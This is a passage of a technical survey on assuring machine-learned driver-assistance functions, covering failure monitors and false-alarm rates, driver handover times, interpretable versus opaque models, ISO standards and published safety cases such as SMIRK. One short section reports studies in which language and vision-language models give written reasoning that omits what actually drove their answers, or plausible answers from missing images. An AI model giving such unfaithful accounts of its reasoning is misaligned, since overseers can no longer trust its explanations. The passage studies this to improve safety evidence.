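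*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) presents models, developed with BMW, that predict disengagements, when an automated driving system can't continue and a human has to resolve the situation. The models learned from recorded failures, using camera images, planned trajectories and the state of the car. Combined, the models predicted more than 86% of failures seven seconds in advance.

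The table compares the results, with false alarms given as a share of the harmless cases. The crash predictor's figures are calculated from its published precision and accuracy.

| Monitor | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules (Salvi and colleagues) | 0% | 3% |
| Neural network, same test | 85% | 77% |
| Random guessing, same test | 40% | 43% |
| Ten-frame crash predictor, clear weather (Shafaei) | 75% | 5% |
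| Ten-frame crash predictor, rain | 45% | 6% |
| Disengagement predictor, 7 s ahead (Kuhn) | over 86% | under 15% |

### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 15% may sound tolerable, but it applies to every harmless moment of driving, and there are far more of these than failures. If a share π of cases is dangerous and the monitor catches a share r of them, with a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are genuine is

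rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If an automated car fails once in ten hours and the monitor makes one judgement every ten seconds, the monitor makes 3,600 judgements per failure. With r = 86% and f = 15%, it produces about 540 false alarms for each failure, or 54 an hour, and fewer than one alarm in 600 is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.024%.

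Shafaei's live simulation had this problem. The simulated car had 246 collisions over 50,000 time steps, and the ten-frame network detected 147 of them. Shafaei reports poor precision and attributes it to the rarity of collisions. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, as in the clear-weather test, there were about 2,500 false alarms, or 17 for every collision detected. The actual number may have been lower, because half of the harmless test images came from moments just before a crash and were unusually hard to judge.

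The test labels also affect how useful a correct alarm is. Images from a few frames before a crash counted as safe, so the network learned to warn at the last moment. An automatic brake might still reduce the impact, but a driver would have no time to respond.

Requiring three alarms in a row removes isolated false alarms but delays the response by 0.2 s if the monitor checks ten images a second. It doesn't remove false alarms that persist, for example throughout a rain shower. A developer can also match the response to the reliability of the alarm. A car might lengthen its gap slightly on weak evidence, but 54 takeover requests an hour would be unacceptable.

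### Monitors that share the predictor's camera

A monitor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the predictor. Suppose a lane detector gives a bad estimate in 1% of images and the monitor misses 10% of the bad estimates. If the two failures are independent, 0.1% of images contain an undetected error. Now suppose half of the bad estimates occur in glare, and the monitor misses 80% of those because it relies on the same camera. If it still misses 10% of the rest, it misses 45% of all bad estimates, and 0.45% of images contain an undetected error.

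Shafaei found that the ten-frame network missed 55% of dangerous cases in rain, up from 25% in clear weather. A single-frame version that also estimated its uncertainty caught more of the dangerous cases in rain than in clear weather, but over half of its alarms in rain were false. Its average uncertainty rose by about 30%, which indicated that conditions had changed.

Kuhn's results suggest that a predictor independent of the camera might be less accurate on average. The model that used only the car's state, such as its speed, steering angle and rate of turn, was 78.8% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the one that used only camera images. However, glare doesn't directly affect the state-based model's inputs. Combining all three kinds of input gave 89.1% accuracy. For lane detection, a stored map offers a similar check, because it may show that the road is straight where the camera is following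 a diverging tar seam.

### Longer gaps and backup detectors

After an alarm, the car needs a safer fallback. For a gap predictor, the obvious one is to ignore the prediction and use a longer gap, but opening that gap takes time. If the car slows to 28 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, the gap grows by 2 m every second, so extending it from 30 m to 66 m takes at least 18 s. A warning seven seconds ahead would add at most 14 m. The car should therefore start with a long gap in uncertain conditions and shorten it only when there is good evidence for doing so.

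A lane detection system can switch to a simpler detector or a different sensor. The backup must already be running, and it must fail in different conditions from the main detector. If a context predictor controls the switch, the system must also avoid switching back and forth every time the prediction changes, since each switch can shift the estimated lane centre.

Kuhn tried a more gradual approach for object detection. A separate model predicts how well each sensor will perform, and the system gives less weight to those likely to fail. This improved the detection network's performance by a modest 4.6%. The car also avoids an abrupt switch and can keep using whatever information the weaker sensor still provides.

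### Handing over to the driver

The driver is the last fallback in driver assistance. The response times of 1.5 to 2 s mentioned earlier are for people already controlling the car, and the BlueCruise crashes and Ford's trial show that supervising drivers may not respond at all. A developer therefore can't assume that the driver will respond to a takeover request.

A driver's mood may also affect whether they take over. Shafaei asked 337 people what they would do in a highly automated car. Most said they would take over when happy or excited, but respondents generally preferred to let the car drive when angry, anxious or sad. The survey collected opinions, mostly from people in their twenties, and did not measure actual takeovers. The answers suggest some drivers will be least willing to take control when a difficult situation has made them anxious.

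The time the driver has to respond depends on which function hands over. The table assumes that the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the function stops acting immediately. For ACC, it gives the latest moment the driver can begin full braking at 9 m/s² and still avoid a collision. For lane keeping, it gives the time until a centred car reaches the lane line, so the driver has to steer before then.

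| Function that stops | Situation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | Gap of 45 m, lead vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² | 5.9 s |
| ACC | Gap of 66 m, lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² | 2.4 s |
| ACC | Gap of 30 m, lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| Lane keeping | Straight road, heading wrong by 1° | 1.5 s |
| Lane keeping | Bend with a radius of 600 m, car continues straight | 1.0 s |

The ACC has more time than lane keeping in ordinary traffic because nothing happens until the vehicle ahead slows down. When lane keeping stops on a bend, the car begins to leave its lane at once. Even a driver watching the road may react too late, and one looking at a screen almost certainly will.

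Both functions should therefore continue to act while they alert the driver to intervene. If the ACC keeps braking at 3.5 m/s² during the hard stop, the driver has 4.6 s instead of 2.4 s with the 66 m gap, but only 1.75 s instead of 1.2 s with the 30 m gap. The larger gain at 66 m is another reason to keep a long gap before anything goes wrong.

Lane keeping can continue along the last trusted lane estimate. At the sideways drift of 0.15 m per second from the earlier example of four lane points, a centred car on a straight road would reach the line in about 5 s. Doubling the heading error would reduce this to 2.6 s. That may be enough time for an attentive driver to take the wheel, but only if the monitor raises the alarm before the car starts to follow the wrong line.

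## How the demand for interpretability narrows the choice of model

When an ACC shortens its gap in the rain, engineers need to find out why before they can fix it. This is easier with an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read and check, than with one that needs a second method to explain it. But different people need to understand different things about a gap predictor, and a readable model does not help all of them.

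The developer has to find the part of the model that chose 1.0 s and change it without making other predictions worse. An assessor, who judges the safety evidence, has to trace a requirement, such as the rain rule, from the hazard it addresses to the part of the model that satisfies it. A readable model makes both jobs easier.

The driver never sees the model and only needs to anticipate what the car will do. A decision tree with 500 leaves may change the following distance for reasons no driver could guess, while a neural network is easier to anticipate if a fixed rule stops it from shortening that distance in rain.

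A crash investigator mainly needs a record of the inputs and the exact version of the model, because a computer can rerun a neural network as precisely as a decision tree. After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB could rule out one speed-limit feature with simple arithmetic because the feature follows a fixed rule. With a learned speed predictor, investigators would have needed the stored inputs to do the same. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) also starts from the aims of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users.

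### What the standards require

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked which requirements in the standard's 2011 edition still work for learned models. Under the standard, software units should be simple, readable and comprehensible. Its verification methods include walk-throughs and inspections, in which people examine the implementation by hand, so they must be able to read it.

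Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard's list remains usable when nobody can. They gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it merely recommends it, then calculated

score = total weight of the usable methods / total weight of all methods

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model, no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
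| Specification, unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

About three quarters of the standard's verification methods can't be used on a model that people can't interpret, but almost all of its testing methods can, because a test needs only inputs and outputs. These figures cover only the standard's list of methods and don't measure how much less safe the car becomes. They also date from 2018, and tools like α,β-CROWN can now prove that small uninterpretable networks follow simple rules.

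Readability still helps with testing. According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 requires developers to assess every failure on the test set, whatever the ASIL. If a gap predictor broke the rain rule 300 times in a test, a developer with a five-leaf tree could trace the failures to a few leaves. With a network, the developer would first have to work out which failures have a common cause. A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. The BMW models, for example, may have recognised an active ACC by the resting accelerator pedal. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers check why a test passed or failed.

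Two further proposals for adapting ISO 26262 bear on the choice of model. The first is that developers should program a safety requirement by hand if they can specify it completely, and use machine learning only for the rest. For the gap predictor, this means programming the minimum gap in rain and learning only the driver's preference above that minimum. The second is that where developers do use machine learning, they should choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. ISO 26262 itself does not name any permitted or forbidden model class.

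ISO has since published separate guidance for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI methods in general, and according to its introduction, the field is too varied and changes too fast for detailed product requirements. Neural networks appear to be within its scope, as one annex deals with identifying software units inside them.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) searches ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and other assurance guidance for demands that developers explain their models. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, but does so in an informative annex, which gives guidance and sets no requirements. The firmer demand comes from the standard's safety analysis, which Priyadershi links to a model of how causes lead to failures. Priyadershi acknowledges that turning such clauses into testable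 criteria takes judgement, since the standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods.

The possible measures in an ISO draft from August 2024 also include interpretable internal features and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. Both help people examine models they cannot read directly. Neither standard therefore rules out a class of model, but a developer who chooses an opaque one has to provide other evidence in place of direct inspection.

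### Seven models for the same gap setting

The table compares seven candidate models for predicting which of four gap settings a driver wants. The BMW studies tested only support vector machines and random forests, so they don't show how much less accurate the more readable models would be.

| Model | What a person can read | What engineers can prove | Data it needs | Thousands of signals, or images |
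|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or rule list | The full path to each answer, if the model is small | Any rule about its inputs, leaf by leaf | Enough examples for every leaf | Uses a few signals and ignores the rest; unsuited to raw images |
| Additive model | One curve per signal | Exact limits, if the signals can vary independently | Examples across each signal's range | Needs a short list of signals; unsuited to raw images |
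| Bayesian network | Named causes and their probabilities | Exact probabilities, if the network is small | Examples of each combination of causes | Tables soon become too large; unsuited to raw images |
| Gaussian process | Which recorded moments resemble this one | Limits, often loose | Little, but computing cost rises steeply | Similarity is hard to define for either |
| Support vector machine | The weights, if the boundary is flat | Exact limits if flat, loose ones if curved | Moderate amounts | Accepts many signals; needs prepared features for images |
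| Boosted trees | Each small tree, but not their combined effect | Rules, after much splitting | Many varied examples | Good with many signals; unsuited to raw images |
| Deep network | Almost nothing directly | Simple rules for small networks | The most, especially for images | Handles both |

An additive model calculates the time gap by adding a separate contribution from each signal. Suppose it starts from 1.4 s. Rain adds 0.3 to 0.6 s, a speed above 25 m/s adds 0.1 to 0.3 s, and dense traffic takes off up to 0.2 s. The shortest gap it can give in rain above 25 m/s is

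1.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.6 s

which is below the rain rule's minimum of 1.8 s. The engineer can see at once how much each signal contributes, and can fix the fault by raising the whole rain curve by 0.2 s. Unlike the sum of two trees in the earlier proof, this minimum needs no splitting, because each contribution depends on a different signal. The weakness is that a plain additive model can't represent a driver who wants a longer gap in rain only at night, unless the developer adds a joint term for rain and darkness.

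Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Nobody can follow the sum of several hundred trees that each test many signals. But if every tree tests only one signal, the developer can add up all the trees for speed, all those for rain and so on, to get an additive model with one curve per signal. Comparing this restricted version with the full one shows how much accuracy the developer gains by giving up readability.

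A Bayesian network shows named causes as nodes and stores a probability table for each. It can still produce an estimate when a sensor reading is missing, but its tables grow quickly with the number of causes. If the preferred gap depends on ten causes with three states each, its table has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rows. The largest recording in the first BMW study had fewer than half that many samples.

With a Gaussian process, an engineer can see which past moments most influenced a prediction, and this may be enough to find a bad recording. But the model gives no general rule that an assessor could check.

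The support vector machines in that study compared moments of driving in a similar way. Segler and colleagues scaled every signal to lie between 0 and 1 and used the similarity

exp(−Σ(difference in each signal)² / n)

where n is the number of signals. With 30 signals, changing one of them from 0 to 1 can lower the similarity by about 3%. With 12,000 signals, the effect is less than 0.01%. In a model that uses every signal, the wipers therefore have almost no influence of their own that an engineer could look for.

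Using fewer signals also helped accuracy on the gap setting. Models using the signals picked by the best selection algorithm matched or beat the model with all signals in seven of the eight cars. For this task, a short list of inputs makes simple models practical without an obvious loss of accuracy.

### Inputs selected inside the car

A short list of signals helps the assessor only if someone knows which signals are on it. Segler and colleagues describe two ways to use the selected signals. An engineer can review them and build them into the function by hand, but this becomes impractical when every driver needs a different set. Alternatively, the car can feed them to the model automatically, but then the model's inputs are "not fully transparent at design-time" and the function needs the extra verification mentioned earlier.

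There are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 30 signals out of 12,000, so nobody can review every set in advance. The developer can't read even a five-leaf tree before release, because they don't know what conditions it will test.

Chance correlations are another problem. If each of 12,000 irrelevant signals had a one in a thousand chance of appearing strongly related to the gap in one driver's recording, about 12 would, enough to fill more than a third of the 30 places. Such correlations are most likely when a driver has changed the gap only a few times. For example, the car might learn to shorten the gap whenever a certain radio station is on, because the driver listens to it on the way to work.

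The algorithms best suited to running inside a car produce a list of signals that is harder to interpret. One ranked all the signals in 0.4 seconds, while the most accurate algorithm for the gap setting took 3.9 hours. The fast algorithm scores each signal separately, so it can pick several that carry the same information, such as the speeds of all four wheels. An engineer who saw that one wheel speed had little influence could wrongly conclude that speed hardly mattered.

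A developer can deal with much of this by approving a list of perhaps 200 signals before release and letting each car choose only from that list. Salay and Czarnecki propose a suitable criterion, that every input should be causally related to the output. They suggest using explanations of individual predictions to find the influential inputs and having an expert judge them. Such an explanation can show that the model relies on the radio station, but the expert has to decide whether the station affects the gap the driver wants.

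The list also needs some compulsory signals. Without a rain signal, the model can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones, so it can satisfy the rain rule only by choosing a long gap at every speed above 25 m/s, whatever the weather.

Personalised models are a strong reason to prefer a tree. Checking a tree's leaves is fast enough that the car can do it every time it retrains the model, and keep the old model if the new one fails. A large network would need either a proof tool in every car that takes much more computation, or a fixed clamp on its output.

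### Lane detection and named quantities

Lane detection rules out the most readable models, such as small decision trees, from the start. A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million inputs, none with a stable meaning. With a typical lens, moving the car 0.3 m sideways may shift a lane marking 10 m ahead by about 30 pixels. A decision tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would need new branches for every position of the marking. Convolutional networks avoid this by applying the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.

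A programmer could write a readable detector that looks for long, bright stripes of the right width, but a shiny tar seam also fits that description. Requiring the stripe to be paint doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to define paint in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki describe the same problem with pedestrians, where a rule about arms and legs requires definitions of an arm and a leg.

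The usual compromise is to have a network turn the image into a few named quantities and pass them to a rule that people can read. A lane network could output the offset, the lane width and the direction of each boundary. A rule could then allow lane keeping only if the width is between 2.5 and 4.5 m and the boundaries are parallel to within 0.5°. If the network found the right boundary correctly but mistook a seam that diverged from the lane by 1° for the left one, the rule would reject the estimate. An assessor can check the rule without understanding the network, but the rule will accept two parallel seams that the network mistakes for boundaries if their spacing is within the limits.

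Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, built such a model with Audi to predict the paths of other vehicles. A network reads the recent movements of a vehicle and its neighbours and outputs three numbers. The first is an acceleration a, which a fixed equation turns into the distance travelled:

x = v₀t + ½at²

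The other two, λ and μ, set the size and steepness of an S-shaped sideways movement:

y = λ / (1 + e^(−μτ))

Here τ is time measured from the middle of the prediction period, and the model subtracts the starting value of y so that the path begins at the vehicle. Experts can write rules for these numbers, such as rejecting an acceleration that no car could achieve. On the German highD recordings, the model was about as accurate as a conventional network of the same complexity.

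However, a named quantity does not always mean what its name suggests. Over five seconds, λ = 2 m with μ = 0.4 per second moves a vehicle about 0.92 m sideways, and λ = 8 m with μ = 0.1 per second moves it about 0.99 m. The paths are almost the same, but a rule that limited λ to one lane width would accept the first and reject the second. The network learns only to match the path, so data from gentle movements barely determine λ and μ separately. Rules are safer if they apply to the resulting path, or to quantities the developer has checked against measurements.

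### Hybrids of readable models and networks

The same idea works for car following, where the readable part can be an established model of how people drive. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, put a network in front of the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates acceleration as

a = a_max [1 − (v/v_des)⁴ − (d_des/d)²]

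where v_des is the speed the driver wants and d_des is the desired distance, which depends mainly on the time gap T. The network looks at a driver's past movements and estimates five settings, including T. A further function keeps each setting between the values for a timid and an aggressive driver. For the time gap it is

T = 2 − 1.5 / (1 + e^(−δz))

where z comes from the network and δ is a constant that controls the slope of the curve. Whatever the network does, T stays between 0.5 and 2 s. A developer of a gap predictor could choose limits of 1.8 and 2.2 s in rain and so build the clamp into the model.

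Arbabi and colleagues report that this transparency did not reduce accuracy in simulated merging. But the simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the same equation built into the hybrid, and real drivers may not fit it as well.

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) used recordings of real traffic in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*. Their model assigns a probability to each of a set of possible situations and updates these probabilities with every observation. It then picks the acceleration that should bring the car closest to the preferred situations while reducing uncertainty. It predicted drivers' accelerations significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model and about as well as neural networks in three of four evaluations.

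Engineers can inspect the model's probabilities when it makes a mistake, for example in a near-crash. Suppose that the model gives a 98% probability to steady following and 2% to closing in fast. The image of the car ahead then grows suddenly. If the model has learned from very few such cases that this is only ten times as likely when closing in fast, the probability of closing in rises to just 17%:

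0.02 × 10 / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.17

The car would therefore act as if little had happened. The engineer can see both the mistaken estimate and the number that caused it. Wei and colleagues found that plots of the learned probabilities could help correct errors caused by limited training data.

The evidence covers a narrow range of driving. The 1,254 recordings lasted 14 seconds on average and came from 175 m of a Chinese highway, so the cars averaged at most 45 km/h. The model is also only partly interpretable, because a neural network helps determine how likely each observation is in each situation.

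The most detailed accuracy figures come from lane-change prediction. *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) starts with a physics-based filter that tracks a vehicle under three assumptions: it stays in its lane, moves left or moves right. The assumption that best fits the measurements gains probability. A network takes as input 186 numbers about the vehicle and its surroundings, and adjusts how likely the vehicle is to switch between manoeuvres and how much each measurement counts for each manoeuvre. The network cannot output a manoeuvre directly.

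The table shows F1 scores on highD. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of manoeuvres found, and a perfect score is 1. Byun and Kong averaged it over the three manoeuvres.

| Method | 1 s before crossing the line | 2 s | 3 s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0.534 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.508 |
| Filter adjusted by the network | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.937 |
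| Earlier physics-informed method | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.879 | 0.938 |
| Earlier attention network | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.929 |

The hybrid performs as well as the best earlier method and slightly better than the attention network. It also performs much better than the filter alone, which shows that most of its performance comes from the network. With the published settings, the network can change the odds between two manoeuvres by a factor of up to about 8,100 through the switching probabilities and 55 through the measurements, so it can override almost any physical evidence in the filter. An engineer can see when the probability moved from one manoeuvre to another and which correction moved it, but not why the network made that correction.

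A developer could limit the corrections more tightly, so that the readable part determines more of the output. Byun and Kong's results don't show how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Rudin's argument and the case for testing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the original model completely, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the original. She also disputed the belief that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for data whose inputs have a clear meaning.

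Her first point matters in practice for a gap predictor. A developer might explain a network with a small tree that agrees with it in 95% of cases. If it rains in the other 5%, the tree could disagree with the network every time it rains. An assessor might then see that the tree obeys the rain rule and approve a network that breaks it.

Opponents of a strict interpretability requirement can argue that reading a model doesn't reveal how often it fails. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) relies on statistical methods that apply largely regardless of the technology, with extra care for learned models that overfit. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) puts a run-time monitor around the AI component and verifies the monitor as the safety mechanism under ISO 26262. People also overlook errors in models they can read. The five-leaf tree in the section on proofs broke the rain rule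 only between 25 and 28 m/s, an error that a program would catch but a tired reviewer could easily miss.

This reply is convincing for common conditions but weaker for rare ones, which tests may not cover, and for personalised models that change after release. A monitor can help in those cases, but the monitors described earlier produced far too many false alarms to be sufficient on their own.

Where the inputs are named signals, the measured accuracy gaps mostly support Rudin's view. The hybrids performed about as well as less readable networks, but they all contain networks themselves, so they do not show that a simple tree or additive model would do as well. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, the neural network caught far more hazardous misses than the fuzzy monitor's readable rules. This is weak evidence against Rudin's view, because the network raised so many false alarms that random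 alarms at the same rate would have caught about 77% of the misses, not much less than the network's 85%. For ACC settings, the fairest test would be to train all seven models on the same recordings and compare their unsafe errors.

In lane detection, by contrast, no readable model can replace the network that processes the image, so the practical choice is between testing the network as it is and adding explanations of what it does.

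### Can explanations be trusted?

Some popular explanation methods have failed basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that the saliency maps from certain methods hardly changed. Those maps therefore revealed little about what the network had learned, though other methods passed the test. This matters for lane detection because a map that only traces edges will highlight the lane markings, and an engineer may take this as proof that the network relies on them.

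A developer can often test a gap predictor directly. If it output a gap of 1.0 s, the developer can change the wiper signal, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Priyadershi notes that ISO/PAS 8800 lists this kind of counterfactual analysis. The test is accurate for the inputs tried but does not cover others, and it can mislead if the changed inputs could not occur together, such as wipers at full speed with a dry rain sensor.

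Recent driving models that process both images and language also give their reasons in words. For example, a model might write that it will keep a longer gap because the road is wet. That sentence may explain the model's actual reasoning, or it may be a justification that a person might give for the same decision. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish the two and accept only an explanation of the actual reasoning as safety evidence.

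Research on language models gives reason for caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the first option. The models often followed this pattern on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models, which often gave plausible answers about a driving scene even when the images were badly degraded or missing.

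Xie and colleagues studied answers to questions about driving, so their results don't show how closely a model's reasoning matches its steering or braking. A developer could test that by editing the written reasoning before the model chooses an action. If the model has written that the road is wet, the developer can change "wet" to "dry" and leave the image unchanged. If the gap to the car ahead never changes in such tests, the sentence about the wet road probably did not influence it.

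## The safety case and what approval requires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers use it to combine evidence from methods that each cover only part of the system's safety. A proof can show that the ACC keeps its distance at all four gap settings, but drivers may still stop watching the road once a model picks the setting. Shadow running can show which gap the predictor would have chosen, though engineers can't learn from it how the car would have braked. With the safety case, an assessor can see which test each conclusion depends on and which conclusions have no test behind them.

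### A safety case for the learned gap

The claim that the learned gap setting does not make ACC less safe than the fixed setting depends on which fixed setting is used for comparison. A predictor that copies a tailgater's 1.0 s gap fails against a factory setting of 1.8 s but passes against the tailgater's own setting. Here, the fixed setting is whichever of the four gaps the driver last chose with the button, because the predictor replaces that choice.

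| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The ACC keeps a safe distance at every setting, and while the setting changes | Proof of the controller's code for all four settings | A lead vehicle that brakes harder than the proof assumes |
| In rain, the gap is never below 1.8 s | Proof of the clamp, which has its own rain signal | A rain sensor that misses drizzle |
| In hard stops, the predictor has rarely made the gap shorter than the driver wanted | Shadow running: 300 hard stops without such an error put the rate below 1% | Hard stops in conditions missing from the recordings |
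| Drivers respond as well as they do with the fixed setting | Trials with and without the predictor | Drivers who stop watching the gap because the car manages it |
| All of this stays true after release | Fleet monitoring, and new checks after every change | A retrained model, or a market with different traffic |

If engineers are 95% sure of each sub-claim, the chance that all five hold may still be as low as 75%.

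The driver's response is the weakest part of the safety case. Suppose that 20% of hard stops happen at the 1.0 s gap when drivers choose a fixed setting, and that the predictor cuts this to 15%. Suppose also that, with the fixed setting, the driver and the emergency brake together fail in 1% of the stops at that gap. If drivers pay less attention with the predictor and this failure rate rises to 1.33%, the predictor no longer reduces failures, because 15% × 1.33% and 20% × 1% both come to about 0.2% of all hard stops.

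Reliably telling 1% from 1.33% takes about 16,000 short-gap hard stops with each version of the ACC. At one hard stop per 100 hours, that is 8 to 11 million hours of driving per version. A large fleet can drive that much in months, but no developer can do so before release. Until then, developers have to rely on indirect measures, such as how long drivers in a simulator look away from the road.

The safety argument can be shorter if the model may lengthen the driver's chosen gap but never shorten it, because the design then guarantees the sub-claim about hard stops. The developer still has to show that the extra braking and cut-ins do less harm than the added distance prevents, and that drivers stay attentive. A driver who wants a shorter gap in dense traffic still has to press the button.

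### What the standards for AI add

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and it rates ISO/PAS 8800:2024 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned battery-charge estimator, first separates the parts that stay under ISO 26262 from those that need the additional guidance. For a gap predictor, the clamp and the code that reads the signals would stay under ISO 26262, and the trained model would come under ISO/PAS 8800.

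The developer then writes safety requirements for the model and links each one, in both directions, to requirements on the data. For example, a safety requirement about sleet needs recordings of driving in sleet. If an assessor later finds that those recordings are faulty, they can follow the link back to the safety requirement that has lost its support. After release, the developer monitors the model and must re-approve any modified version before it goes back into use.

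Abbaspour and colleagues derive such requirements for their detector, which identifies where hands-off driving is allowed. The detector must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must output a confidence value at least five times a second, and the car must request a safe state within 100 ms if that value falls below 0.80.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. At five outputs a second, ten hours produce 180,000 outputs, of which the 99% limit allows 1,800 to be wrong. The other limit, one false classification in ten hours, matches this only if that classification lasts six minutes. The example target for the whole function is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so at most one in a thousand false classifications may lead to an undesired event. Nothing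 in the list of requirements supports that ratio. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and propose tightening the thresholds until test results meet the target.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. Hodge and colleagues point out that the standard sets objectives but does not specify how to verify or quantify them. An error budget can supply what is missing for a gap predictor, but two developers could comply with the same clauses using budgets that differ tenfold.

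ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, so it does not apply to ACC with a supervising driver, but its treatment of the period after release is still a useful model. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) takes four activities from it: monitoring the fleet, handling incidents, managing changes and updating cars in the field. For example, a maker of gap predictors could halt a staged release if hard braking at short gaps became more common than expected from shadow running.

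### SMIRK, a complete published case

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is a procedure for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and together the stages produce 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

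In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and published the whole safety case. SMIRK exists only in a simulator and is designed for rural roads. Radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network determines from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects detections that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones. The table shows the results on 208,884 images reserved for verification.

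| Requirement | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections. With the safety cage, the system meets all three requirements, but it misses almost 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 m as the network alone.

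Borg and colleagues checked children separately, as the most difficult group, and found that the limits held. However, one limit appears not to have held for men, based on the published counts. The safety cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, of which 2,546 were men and 13 were women. If men made up a third of the pedestrians at that distance, as they did overall, the system missed more than 8% of them. The log of known errors covers children, hidden pedestrians and the cage's poor performance at close range, but not the difference between men and women.

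The researchers then ran the complete system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The system began braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car started at 16 m/s and hit a pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. The pedestrian had started 20 m away and run towards the car, which left about a second to brake. Prompt full braking could have cut the car's speed by several metres per second in that time. The run still met the test criterion, which required only that emergency braking begin.

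SMIRK never braked for the wrong object in 26 further runs, which covered 13 scenarios and varied repeats of them. The objects were all spheres, cubes, cones or pyramids, so the runs were far from a random sample of real driving. Even a random sample of that size would only put the rate of false braking below about 11%. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator offers few realistic negative examples and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

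The case shows that outsiders can apply AMLAS from start to finish, and that even a very simple function needs a long argument. The published counts also let readers find problems that the researchers missed. Carmakers may be unwilling to be so open. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for counterarguments

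A developer who looks only for supporting evidence will usually find some. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, therefore requires developers to write down defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, like those in the last column of the gap predictor's table. Developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the SMIRK case, a useful defeater would have been "the safety cage may reject one group of pedestrians more often".

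Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick, developed a template for safety cases and applied it to a driving system from Wayve, in which one network performs the whole driving task. They divide the vehicle's life into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updates in the field. For each stage they examine people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and how well the evidence on each has been checked. The resulting case has at least 150 parts, not counting defeaters.

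The template makes it hard to forget a topic, and it also covers the period after release, where Chen and colleagues consider AMLAS incomplete. But the published evidence consists mainly of documents. For example, the claim that suitable people planned the tests is supported by their CVs and a report checking their qualifications. The published tables contain no error rates for the driving system and no column for defeaters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence and plan to add quantitative models.

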